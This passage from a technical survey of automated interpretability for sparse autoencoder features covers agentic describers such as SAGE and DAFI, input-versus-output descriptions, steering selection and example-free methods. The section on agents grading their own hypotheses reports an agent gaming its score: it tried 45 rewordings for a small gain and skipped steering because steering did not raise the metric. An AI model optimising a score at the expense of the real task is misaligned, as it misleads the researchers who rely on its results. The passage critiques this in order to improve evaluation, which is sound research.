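Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *automating interpretability with agents 2*, started from the failures of delphi, the one-shot pipeline. They manually checked its descriptions of 50 features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and judged 19 inadequate. Of these, seven were too broad or too narrow, seven missed that the feature was mainly about the next token, two were factually wrong, and three were hard to read.

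One agent could sample activations at different strengths, steer the model, and score its own descriptions. It could also write pairs of texts that differed only in the proposed trigger, or edge cases meant to disprove a description. In one investigation, a feature that seemed to respond to "video" was actually about recorded evidence, and sentences about music videos didn't activate it.

The researchers compared the agent with delphi and with human interpretability researchers who used Neuronpedia's tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the automated descriptions and did all the scoring. The table gives average scores for 27 features:

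| Who wrote the description | Detection | Fuzzing | Text similarity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The agent and delphi each had the best score on 13 features. The contrast with SAGE may come partly from the baselines, since delphi doesn't rely only on the ten strongest passages, and partly from the models, since Haiku is smaller than GPT-5. The measures also matter, because the SAGE experiments found only a modest gain on held-out text.

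The low scores for human descriptions are harder to interpret. For one feature, delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the human description, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Both descriptions should lead a scorer to accept a passage with "so far", so much of the gap probably reflects how well Haiku could apply the longer wording. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the human descriptions better, but they judge by their own criteria, which the human writers were trying to meet.

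They also suggest that the features themselves may limit the scores, because many have no clean meaning that fits in a sentence. They call their evidence for this weak. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring description beat both delphi and the agent, so either delphi and the agent had not reached that limit or picking the highest score inflated the script's result.

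### What the loop costs

SAGE uses about 26,500 tokens per turn when it starts with ten descriptions. (The paper gives the default as four in one place and ten in another.) Liu and colleagues measured 796,000 tokens per feature, or about 30 such turns. That is about 800 times the roughly 1,000 tokens that EleutherAI counted for a one-shot description. Even at $0.10 per million tokens, running SAGE on the 2.3 million *Qwen-Scope* features of Qwen3-8B would cost about $183,000.

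A general-purpose agent can use far more tokens. In Liu and colleagues' unrestricted test on 25 features, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used 13.3 million tokens per feature. Claude Code also had to describe the features' effects on the output.

Parkhamchuk and Payne paid between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. At those prices, the same Qwen collection would cost between $0.9 million and $3.9 million. A thousand features would cost at most $1,700, so it makes more sense to reserve agents for the features that a conclusion depends on.

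In several runs, Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent found a correct description partway through and then revised it into a worse one. It also lost track of early findings in runs of 60,000 to 350,000 tokens, until the researchers added a tool for saving notes and reading them back before the final answer.

### When an agent grades its own hypothesis

The model that proposes a hypothesis usually also writes the tests for it, so the same blind spot can affect both. EleutherAI pointed out this problem with generated tests in 2024. For the "stop" feature, a model might write only texts with "don't" and never test "won't".

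Asking the agent to look for counterexamples to its own description helps, but it can test only the alternatives it generates. Close negatives from real text don't depend on those alternatives. Another option is to generate test texts from the feature's activating examples instead of its description, as Tian and colleagues did.

Repeated testing can also let a wrong description pass by luck. Suppose an agent writes five texts per round and stops when at least four of them activate the code. If a poor description produces texts that activate the code half the time, it has a 19% chance of passing in one round. If the agent keeps rewording the description without improving it, the chance of at least one pass in ten rounds is 87%.

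The sequential tests that Khera developed for ablations stay valid no matter when a researcher stops testing, but they test a claim fixed in advance. An agent changes its claim in response to the results, so the tests that led to the final wording aren't independent evidence for it.

An agent that sees its score can also start optimizing for it. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent spent five rounds testing theories about one feature, then tried 45 rewordings seeking a 2% gain, without investigating further. It rarely used its steering tool, because learning what a feature does to the output didn't raise detection or fuzzing scores. Over successive versions of the prompt, its descriptions also became more like delphi's.

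*SAEExplainer* trains its explainer with activation scores as the reward. If this reward favours narrow descriptions, the explainer could learn to write them for every feature, including features the researchers never check.

A fair final test would fix the description first, then use passages that are new to the agent and absent from its training data, including some that resemble activating passages but do not activate the code. A different model should score the description, using a different measure from the one the agent optimised. SAGE's predictive test meets part of this standard because it uses held-out passages. People could also compare the agent's description with a one-shot description on new activating and inactive passages, without knowing which description is the agent's.

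## Does what activates a code match what the code does?

Suppose a sparse feature is active on "cat" and "kitten", and strengthening it makes the model more likely to write "cute" and "lovely". The input-side description (what activates the feature) would be "cats", and the output-side description (what it makes the model do) would be "affectionate words". Liu and colleagues use this example to show that either description alone is incomplete. "Cats" would help someone search for passages about cats, but it would mislead someone who strengthened the feature expecting the model to write more about cats.

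Such mismatches are expected in a network trained to predict the next token, because a feature that is active on "eligible" is more useful if it promotes "apply" than if it promotes "eligible" again. Detection, fuzzing and simulation can't reveal these mismatches because they check only what activates a feature.

### Output features

Paulo and colleagues define an output feature as one whose effect on the model's output is easy to explain in ordinary language. Their example is the "reputation" feature from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. Strengthening it makes the model write words about reputation, but the description of the inputs that activate it scored only 0.6 on detection. The feature is active where such words are likely to come next, so an explainer has to work out what Gemma is about to predict.

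Paulo and colleagues expect this problem to grow as models become more capable. Describing a feature's inputs means approximating everything the model computed before it, while a few words may still be enough to describe its effect. But a low input-side score doesn't by itself identify an output feature. At layer 32, features with low fuzzing scores tended slightly to have higher intervention scores, but this tendency was weaker in the early layers and in layer 41.

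### An early test on neurons

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons matched both what activates the neurons and what the neurons do. They sampled 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8.

For the input side, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put each one in a sentence. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the description. The neurons were active on 64% of the phrases that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions fit 50% of the text that activated the neurons. One neuron, described as "days of the week", was active on "Wednesday" and in a sentence about Philadelphia, but not on "Thursday". The test is strict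 because any activation above zero counts. But these were supposed to be the best descriptions in the collection, and higher simulation scores within the sample didn't go with better results (correlation −0.1).

To test how neurons affect the output, the researchers swapped activations between prompts. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons encode the year, giving them the values they have on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The score is the share of prompt pairs for which the swap produces the expected answer.

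Huang and colleagues ran such tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. For each concept they ranked the neurons in three ways and swapped the top 1% to 100%:

- by the score of their GPT-4 descriptions, for neurons described in terms of the concept;
- by how selectively they were active on the relevant tokens in the test prompts;
- at random.

On most tasks, choosing neurons by their descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random. It worked better for numbers, but still far worse than choosing by activity. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the most selective activity accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. The descriptions therefore left out information in the neurons' activity about which ones mattered.

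This is an early result on the neurons of an old model, many of which are polysemantic. Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted, so even a perfect description of one neuron would have failed, though sparse features might do better.

### Describing a code by what it promotes

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) give the explainer evidence about a feature's effects and compare two ways of collecting it.

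Vocabulary projection treats the feature's direction v as if it were the model's final activation and converts it into a score for every token:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

W_U is the unembedding matrix, and LayerNorm is the rescaling step right before it. As an example without the rescaling, suppose v is (1, 2) and the unembedding vectors for "cute", "cat" and "fierce" are (1, 3), (3, 0) and (0, −2). The dot products are 7, 3 and −4, so the direction promotes "cute" most and suppresses "fierce". The explainer gets the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens and writes a description from them. This method takes one matrix multiplication and no input text, but it ignores what later layers do with the feature.

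The other method, TokenChange, includes those layers. It runs 32 random passages of 32 tokens through the model, once normally and once with the feature clamped to a high value. It then averages the change in each token's logit over all positions and shows the explainer the tokens whose logits changed most.

The input and output evidence was combined in two ways. One was to put the activating examples and the token lists into a single prompt, and the other was to write a separate description from each and join them. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions. The features came from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and the neurons came from the instruction-tuned Llama.

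The researchers then tested each description in two ways. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the researchers steered the model separately with the feature and with two random features at matched strength, and a judge model had to pick which of the three sets of texts fit the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

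Descriptions based on activating examples did better on the input test, and those based on effects did better on the output test, often by up to 15% to 30%. Combining all three sources usually beat any one of them on both tests. For Gemma 2, the gain over the best single source was 6% to 10%. The exception was on the input test for Llama's neurons, where a more elaborate method remained ahead. It generated several descriptions from activating examples and kept the one with the best simulation score.

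These gains are consistent, but both tests are coarse. A description passes the input test by any margin, however small, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the output test fairly noisy. Output-side scores were much lower for features of MLP layers (45% to 50%) than for features of the residual stream (about 66%). A list of tokens also can't capture a role that isn't tied to particular words, such as tracking a token's position in the text.

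The tokens a feature promotes or suppresses can also help to activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma features that had no recorded activations on Neuronpedia and built 1,600 prompts for each one, based on evidence about its effect on the model's output. They activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP features with at least one prompt. For 73% of the features that activated, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough. This test is easy to pass because each feature had so many attempts and any activation counted as success. But the results suggest that what activates a feature is often related to what the feature does, even when the two differ.

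### DAFI's three hypotheses

DAFI (Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation), the agent that Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, treats the relation between the ends as something to describe and test in its own right. For each feature it maintains three hypotheses:

- an input hypothesis, such as "words for cats";
- an output hypothesis, such as "affectionate words";
- a functional hypothesis, which connects them, such as "mentions of cats make affectionate language more likely".

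A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, writes the hypotheses and revises whichever ones fail, for up to ten rounds. Each has its own score.

For the input score, the model writes prompts that should activate the feature and closely related prompts that shouldn't. Act is the share of the first group that activates the feature, and Bnd is the share of the second group that doesn't. The score is their harmonic mean:

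S_in = 2 × Act × Bnd / (Act + Bnd)

If nine of ten prompts about cats and four of ten prompts about dogs activate the feature, Act is 0.9, Bnd is 0.6 and the score is 0.72. A hypothesis needs at least 0.8 on both Act and Bnd to pass.

For the output score, DAFI strengthens the feature in passages where it is already active, by default at the token where it is most active. It records the 30 tokens whose logits rise most and the 30 whose logits fall most. A judge model marks the tokens that match the output hypothesis, and the score is

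S_out = (matching rises − matching falls) / all rises

Here each term is a sum of logit changes, and falls are counted as positive amounts. Suppose the logit for "cute" rises by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "whiskers" by 1, while "fierce" falls by 1.5. "Affectionate words" matches "cute" and "lovely", so it scores 5/6, or 0.83. "Adjectives for animals" also matches "fierce", which lowers its score to 3.5/6, or 0.58. Both scores are above the pass mark of 0.5. Subtracting the falls discourages broad descriptions, which could otherwise score well by matching everything.

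The functional score is the judge model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the evidence supports the proposed connection. The model bases this rating on both hypotheses, the activating passages and the intervention results. The pass mark is 4.

### Finding triggers one token at a time

DAFI can start from Neuronpedia's activating examples or collect its own through short-context token probing. The probe puts each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary into a very short template, such as the start-of-text marker followed by the token, and records the feature's activation. If the results aren't useful, the agent can try another template.

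One feature in layer 18 was inactive on every token in the basic template. With "Despite" in front, 39 tokens activated it, including "soundness" and "flawless". For another feature, the active token in Neuronpedia's 45 examples was mostly "the". In the probe, it instead activated on "inthe" and Italian forms such as "nella" and "nei", which suggested a meaning close to "in the" across several languages.

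On 100 features, hypotheses that started from the probe reached an average input score of 88.5% after revision, compared with 91.4% for those that started from Neuronpedia's examples. The probe processes 87% fewer tokens than a corpus scan for a single feature. For all 100 features it processed 86% more, because a corpus scan covers every feature at once while some features needed their own extra probes. A template of two or three tokens can't reproduce a trigger that depends on a whole paragraph.

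### How well DAFI did

On the 100 Gemma 2 2B features, revision raised DAFI's input score to 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE. Most of the difference came from the closely related prompts, on which the features stayed inactive as predicted 91.2% of the time for DAFI and 72.8% for SAGE. DAFI's output score was 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange.

The output comparison favours DAFI. TokenChange writes a single description from random passages, while DAFI works on passages that activate the feature, which is also where the score measures the effect. DAFI also revises its hypotheses in response to the scores and keeps the best round. In the wider sample of 250 features, its first drafts averaged only 32.5% on the output score, close to TokenChange's result, and revision raised this to 69.5%. The share of features that passed all three tests rose from 8% to 80%. Some of that improvement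 must be real, but finding out how much would require new passages and a fresh set of interventions.

DAFI also saves successful revisions as written "skills" to use on later features. After it worked through 120 features, its pass rate on 50 others rose from 58% to 92%. The skills also helped on Qwen3-1.7B, though scores there were lower, at 80.5% for input and 49.0% for output.

### How often the ends differ

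Of the 250 features, 215 had input and output hypotheses that both passed. Liu and colleagues sorted these into three groups with the help of a language model and reviewed the results:

| Relation | Share | What activates the feature | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Shift | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
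| Break | 7.0% | "progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" |

A feature is a shift if what activates it differs from what it does but the two have an identifiable connection, and a break if the evidence doesn't establish a connection. Shifts and breaks together make up 70.7% of the features with reliable descriptions of both what activates them and what they do.

The exact share depends on how strictly "equivalent" is defined. Under the instructions given to the language model, a shared topic isn't enough, so a feature that is active on legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "statutes" counts as a shift. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found more mismatches than matches, though by a somewhat smaller margin, when they compared descriptions from activating examples and vocabulary projection for 100 Gemma features. They judged 41% of the pairs similar. In 23% the output side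 was a more general version of the input side, in another 23% the two sides had to be combined to make sense of the feature, and in 13% they had no clear relation.

Two people checked DAFI's functional hypotheses on 40 features without seeing its scores or each other's ratings. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the functional scores, and they agreed with DAFI's pass-or-fail decisions on 38 and 37 of the features. However, both raters were authors of the paper, and they agreed with each other on the relation (equivalent, shift or break) for only 28 features, so the 70.7% is a rough estimate.

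The rest of the evaluation relies on language models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote and judged the hypotheses, so its judgments could be biased towards its own wording. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged the same evidence, it agreed with 87.1% of DeepSeek's pass decisions for output and 80.4% for function. The input score is less exposed to this bias because it uses measured activations, though DeepSeek still chose which prompts to test.

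Of the three scores, the functional score is the easiest to satisfy with an explanation that is merely plausible. One feature is active on "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel", which DAFI explains as isolation evoking strongly negative feelings. A language model could probably explain many unrelated pairs of inputs and outputs just as plausibly. Pairing each input hypothesis with another feature's output hypothesis would show how often the judge accepts a connection that can't be real.

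### Choosing a feature to steer with

People who want to steer a model towards a topic usually pick a feature whose activating examples match the topic. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) shows how this can fail. A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 is active on "primary", which is also its top token under vocabulary projection. Steering with it had no visible effect at low and medium strengths, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 has "hair" as its top projected token but isn't most active on that word. Steering with it at a suitable strength still produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

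Arad and colleagues turn this difference into two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that rank highest in the feature's vocabulary projection. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they strengthen the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and take whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of size |V|, they compute

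P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

and subtract the same quantity for the unsteered model. The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. The "hair" feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

In samples of 100 features per layer, high input scores were typical of the first half of the model and high output scores of the last third. Features in between tended to score low on both. Few features scored high on both, so choosing features for their good activating examples tends to select ones that steer badly.

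Whether better selection makes SAEs competitive for steering is still disputed. *AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark that asks models to follow an instruction while bringing in a given concept. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, the instruction and fluency, and the final score is the harmonic mean. SAE features did badly on it. Arad and colleagues then repeated the test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1:

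| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE features, *AxBench* figures | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, repeated with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe holds against the original figures, but much of it appeared before they applied the filter. Compared with their own unfiltered run, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose feature failed the filter, and a person who needs one of those concepts still has no feature to steer with. Asking the model for the concept worked about twice as well as steering.

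The output-score filter also didn't help when Liu and colleagues tried it on the smaller Gemma 2 2B. They averaged each method's score across different shares of features kept. Selecting features by DAFI's descriptions scored 23% higher than no selection and 31% higher than the filter, so the filter did slightly worse than keeping every feature. The two studies differ in model size, judge and the rule for setting the steering strength, and Liu and colleagues don't treat their result as a refutation of the other study.

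Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that SAE features perform nearly as well as LoRA on *AxBench* after a supervised procedure selects and labels them. This suggests that poor selection and labelling caused some of the earlier failure. But a supervised procedure needs labelled data, and not needing it is one of the main advantages of SAEs. Choosing a single best feature may also be the wrong goal, since an SAE may split a concept across several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that picking the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour is not the best way to steer. Related features that this ranking passes over can steer about as well as the ones it selects.

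An input-side description is useful for listing candidates, but the choice among them should rest on a small steering test of each one. Arad and colleagues' output score needs only one or two short runs per feature, so it is practical to apply before generating longer texts.

### Why one phrase often isn't enough

Some features can be understood only by combining what activates them with what they do. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active on text about business and competition and promotes words about war. Together, these point to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The label "business competition" would leave out the effect, and "war" alone would suggest battlefields.

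In other cases, a short label correctly describes what activates a feature but is misleading about the feature's effect on the output. Neuronpedia labels one Gemma feature "Currency and exchange rates". The feature is active on currency terms, but it promotes "Somalia", "Iraqi" and "Mexican", so steering with it would be more likely to produce text about countries than about money.

Ordinary language is also ambiguous. Huang and colleagues found "related to" in more than 30% of GPT-4's neuron descriptions. "Pizza and related food items" could mean Italian dishes, pizza toppings or both, and a tester has to choose one reading before using the description to make predictions. The researchers suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might work better. That would make the conditions for activity precise, but it still wouldn't describe the effect on the output.

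Gur-Arieh and colleagues also had a language model merge the separate descriptions into a more cohesive one. The merged versions did worse than the other combinations on both tests. A more useful entry for the currency feature would list separately what activates it (currency terms) and what it promotes (the names of countries and nationalities).

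## Can a code be described without looking at examples?

Most of the methods so far begin by running a large body of text through the model. Researchers have to repeat this scan for every new SAE, the examples depend on the corpus, and some features never activate. But each feature's direction and the model's weights are available without any scan. Researchers can ask the model what a direction means, train a language model to describe it, or compare it with the weights.

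### Asking the model what a direction means

A model represents words as vectors, so it may be able to treat a code's direction as if it were a word. In 2024, SelfIE (Chen, Vondrick and Mao) and Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues) used this idea to put a model's activations into words. They inserted an activation into a prompt and let the model continue the text. Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, applied the method to sparse features:

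1. Ask the model for the meaning of the word "X", and start its answer with "The meaning of the word X is".
2. At layer 2, replace the residual stream at each "X" with the feature's decoder direction, multiplied by a chosen scale.
3. Let the model finish the sentence.

If the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the scale is 40, the later layers receive (24, 32) in place of "X". The model gets no text that activates the feature.

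The model's answer depends heavily on the scale. If the scale is too low, answers at different scales contradict each other, probably because the signal is too weak to detect. If the scale is too high, the answers become generic, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific".

Kharlapenko and colleagues choose the scale with two measurements. Self-similarity is the cosine similarity between the feature's direction and the residual stream at the end of the prompt, measured at layer 16. It shows whether the signal got through, but it keeps rising after the answers have become generic. The entropy of the first answer token also rises at high scales, and it often has a local minimum near the best one. After normalising both, they calculate

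α × self-similarity − (1 − α) × entropy

Suppose α is 0.5. Scales of 20, 40 and 100 give self-similarities of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0, and entropies of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9. The combined scores are −0.05, 0.25 and 0.05, so the method picks a scale of 40.

The test used half the features of an SAE for layer 6 of Gemma 2B, after dropping those with low self-similarity. With Llama 70B as the judge, the answers agreed with Neuronpedia's descriptions for about 51% of the features when the judge was given the answers from all 32 scales, and 54% when it was given only those from the three scales with the best combined scores.

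The researchers then checked 100 of the disagreements by hand. With a lenient standard for the model's answers, only the model was right in 33 cases and only Neuronpedia in 9. With a stricter standard, the counts were 20 and 21. For example, one feature is most active on the word "compile". Neuronpedia's description gave the word, while the model's answer gave its meaning.

This check is too noisy to show whether the model's answers or Neuronpedia's descriptions are better. The researchers accepted 44 of Neuronpedia's descriptions in the lenient round and 60 in the strict one, even though only the standard for the model's answers was supposed to change. Neuronpedia's descriptions were also a weak baseline, because GPT-3.5 wrote them from only a few examples.

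The method works worst for features that respond to spelling. For a feature that is active on words starting with "Char", the model produced definitions that seem to come from "charity" and "charming", and a reader could hardly guess the pattern from them. Asking the model to repeat "X" four times instead of defining it partly solves this problem. Low self-similarity flags many failures but misses some, and the right threshold varies by layer.

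*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) adapts the idea to image models. It gives a vision encoder a plain white image, strengthens one feature, and has a language model describe the result. Since the image is blank, anything in the description must come from the feature or from the language model's tendencies.

### Training a model to describe directions

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained Gemma 3 models for the task instead of relying on an ability they might already have. They add the direction v to the activation h at each of the last four tokens of a fixed prompt:

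h′ = h + α n̄ v/‖v‖

Here n̄ is the average length of the four activations, and α is 0.2. If the average length is 50, the method adds a vector of length 10. The method freezes the layers up to the insertion point, so the directions keep their meaning. It uses the ordinary next-token loss to train the later layers to write the feature's description.

The training descriptions come from Neuronpedia, and many of them were unusable. Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features from layer 31 of the 27B model. For 155, the strongest examples had no coherent pattern. Neuronpedia's description was accurate for 23 of the other 45. The researchers therefore had a Qwen model filter the data, keeping features with consistent examples and a specific description that fit at least seven of eight examples. This left 12,000 to 48,000 training pairs per SAE.

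They tested the trained models on features left out of training. The same Qwen model judged whether each new description agreed with Neuronpedia's. At layer 16 of the 27B model, agreement was 52% on a general test set and 56% on a more strictly filtered one. Before training, the model scored 1% to 2%, and training on 1,500 pairs raised this to 36% and 41%. Scores were lower in deeper layers, where less of the model remains to turn the direction into words. At layer 53, the best results on these sets were 27% and 25%.

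The judge was lenient and accepted descriptions that were broader, narrower or strongly associated, so "animals" could count as agreeing with "cats". The test sets also contain only features that passed the filter, and in the sample of 200, only about one feature in nine had both coherent examples and an accurate description. The scores therefore provide little evidence about features with missing or incoherent examples, where a method that needs no examples would be most useful.

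The most practical result is that a trained describer can be reused. The 27B describer reached 64% and 66% agreement on a second SAE for the same layer, though it had never been trained on that SAE. Researchers could therefore get first descriptions for a new SAE without another scan. With a linear map between the two models' activations, the same describer handled features from the 1B model slightly better than a describer trained on that model, but it did worse than the 4B model's own describer.

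### Rewarding descriptions that activate the code

*SAEExplainer* also starts from Neuronpedia's descriptions, with 10,000 to 40,000 per SAE. It then trains the describer on measured activity, using several thousand more features:

1. The describer writes six candidate descriptions of a feature.
2. Another language model writes four short texts from each candidate.
3. The researchers run the texts through the studied model. A candidate's score is the feature's strongest activation on any of its four texts.
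4. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the preferred answer. The rejected answer is the best candidate that scored at least 15% lower.

If the six scores are 40, 36, 30, 12, 5 and 0, the method prefers the candidate with 40 and rejects the one with 30, since 36 is too close. Training then uses direct preference optimisation, which minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))])

where y₊ and y₋ are the preferred and rejected descriptions, π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from the start of the round, σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the model makes the preferred description more likely relative to the rejected one. After one round, the improved describer writes new candidates for a second.

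The table gives results for 300 unseen features from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. Generative accuracy, also used to test SAGE, is how often texts written from a feature's description activate that feature. The input and output tests come from Gur-Arieh and colleagues. Guessing would score about 33% on the output test.

| Who wrote the description | Generative | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default (GPT-4o mini) | 33.9% | 49.0% | 69.3% |
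| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% | 61.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5 | 54.5% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| *SAEExplainer* | 58.4% | 68.0% | 76.0% |

The lead over GPT-5 and Claude is modest, and generative accuracy closely resembles the training reward, although the prompts differ. The reward also encourages narrow descriptions, because one strong activation in four texts is enough for a high score. When the researchers raised the number of candidates from two to ten, generative accuracy rose but the output score fell. They attribute this to narrower descriptions. The input test can't penalise narrow descriptions because its inactive texts are unrelated to the description.

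A test with people is better evidence. Three people each read descriptions of 50 features and, for each feature, chose which of two similar texts activated it. They averaged 43.7 correct choices with *SAEExplainer*, 40.7 with Claude, 37.3 with GPT and 31.0 with Neuronpedia's default descriptions. *SAEExplainer*'s lead over Claude could easily be chance, but its lead of nearly 13 over the default descriptions is too large for that.

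*SAEExplainer* doesn't avoid much of the retrieval work, though. For Gemma 2 9B, it trained on 15,000 of the SAE's 16,384 features, and 10,000 of those already had descriptions generated from examples.

### Copied errors and outside knowledge

A describer trained on existing descriptions may learn their mistakes too. *SAEExplainer* provides evidence of this on Llama's layer 15. After training on descriptions alone, the describer's input score must have been below 48%, because the first round of training on feedback from the feature's activity added 20 points and the second raised the score further, to 68%. The descriptions it had imitated scored 49%. For one feature, the describer wrote "references to naval ships and their specifications" after the imitation stage, and none of the texts written from that description activated the feature. After both rounds of feedback, the description mentioned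 shipbuilding and commissioning for the Royal Navy, and all of the texts written from it activated the feature.

Meng and colleagues don't train on activity. Their filter removes descriptions that don't fit the activating examples, but it has no inactive passages to expose overly broad ones. If the describer repeats such an error, it gets credit for agreeing with Neuronpedia. Meng and colleagues warn that their model may inherit errors and that its output needs independent validation. In a few selected cases, the model's description was better than Neuronpedia's. For example, it described a feature whose strongest token was always "forever" as "forever", where Neuronpedia had "lasting, enduring, eternal states".

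A fluent description could come from the describer's own knowledge rather than from the direction it is given. In *SAEVerbalizer*, the prompt is always the same and the model always picks the most likely next token, so any difference between two descriptions must come from the directions. When Meng and colleagues inserted two directions at once, one for love and enthusiasm and the other for coffee, the model produced "love of coffee".

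These results show that the answer depends on the direction, but they don't show that every detail in it does. *SAEExplainer*'s description of the Dart feature names the language's core library, a file from the Flutter toolkit, and the terms "Zone", "async" and "Future". A model that recognised only "Dart" from the direction could have added the rest from what it knows about the language. The feature activates strongly on the published test text, but that text contains all of these terms, so each would need to be tested separately to show which ones matter.

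Guessing common descriptions can also produce some agreement. In the collection that McCann analysed, answering "plural nouns" for every feature would match 14% of the labels. The 1% to 2% score before training doesn't rule out such guessing, because an untrained model hasn't learned which descriptions are common. When Meng and colleagues trained and tested with α at 0.01 instead of 0.2, agreement on the general test set was still 19%. The model may have read the weak signal or guessed.

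A run with α at zero would measure the guessing, because the model would then give every feature the same description. It would also help to compare each description with a different feature's reference and to insert random directions. Neither paper's main experiments include any of these controls.

Training without existing descriptions would avoid copying their errors. Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) learn this way to describe activations in text that must carry enough information to rebuild them. But the text describes a whole activation, in which dozens of features may be active, so it doesn't give the meaning of any single code.

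### Reading the weights

Comparing a feature with the model's weights takes no describer at all. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculate four things for each feature:

- the input tokens it responds to, from the dot product of its encoder vector with each token's embedding;
- the output tokens it promotes, from vocabulary projection of its decoder direction;
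- its effect on what a token searches for in the next attention layer (the query);
- its effect on how much attention a token attracts from later tokens (the key).

For example, if a feature's encoder vector is (2, −1) and the embeddings of "trust" and "table" are (3, 1) and (1, 2), the dot products are 5 and 0. "Trust" should therefore activate the feature and "table" shouldn't. For attention, the score between features i and j in one head is

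sᵢⱼ = (vᵢW_Q) · (vⱼW_K) / √d

where vᵢ and vⱼ are the decoder directions, W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices, and d is the length of the resulting vectors. A high score means that a token where feature i is active tends to attend to one where feature j is active.

A list of tokens is informative only if the tokens have something in common. Liu and Deng require the top ten to have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and the scores of the top 100 to be concentrated on a few tokens. They set each cutoff at a percentile of one reference layer, usually the median, and apply it to all the others. The table shows the average share of features per layer that pass all three tests:

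| Tokens | Model | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Gemma 2 2B | 50.4% | 24.0% | 9.9% |
| Output | Gemma 2 9B | 50.5% | 25.6% | 10.0% |
| Output | Llama 3.1 8B | 33.4% | 20.8% | 6.9% |
| Input | Gemma 2 2B | 48.8% | 24.7% | 2.7% |
| Input | Gemma 2 9B | 44.9% | 25.2% | 4.5% |
| Input | Llama 3.1 8B | 12.5% | 8.9% | 3.2% |

The usual figure of about a quarter therefore depends on the researchers' cutoff. The pattern across layers is more stable. In Gemma, the share is high in the first and last layers and lower in between. In Llama, informative input tokens are common in the early layers and almost disappear after the first third, while informative output tokens rise from near zero to over 50% in the last layer. Liu and Deng connect this difference to the models' designs, since Gemma uses the same table for embedding and unembedding and Llama doesn't.

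Llama 3 70B's judgments of whether a feature's top five tokens shared a meaning mostly matched the classification (Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the comparison included only features that passed all three tests or failed all three, which leaves out the doubtful cases.

The researchers also ablated features that passed and measured the change in the logit of each feature's top output token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with at most 0.13 for control features. This shows that the predicted effect occurs on real text, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. The researchers measured each control's effect on the passing feature's top token, not its own, and they matched controls on the length of their decoder directions, not on how active they were. They ablated the passing features at the peak of their strongest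 example, which probably removed a much larger vector than ablating the controls did.

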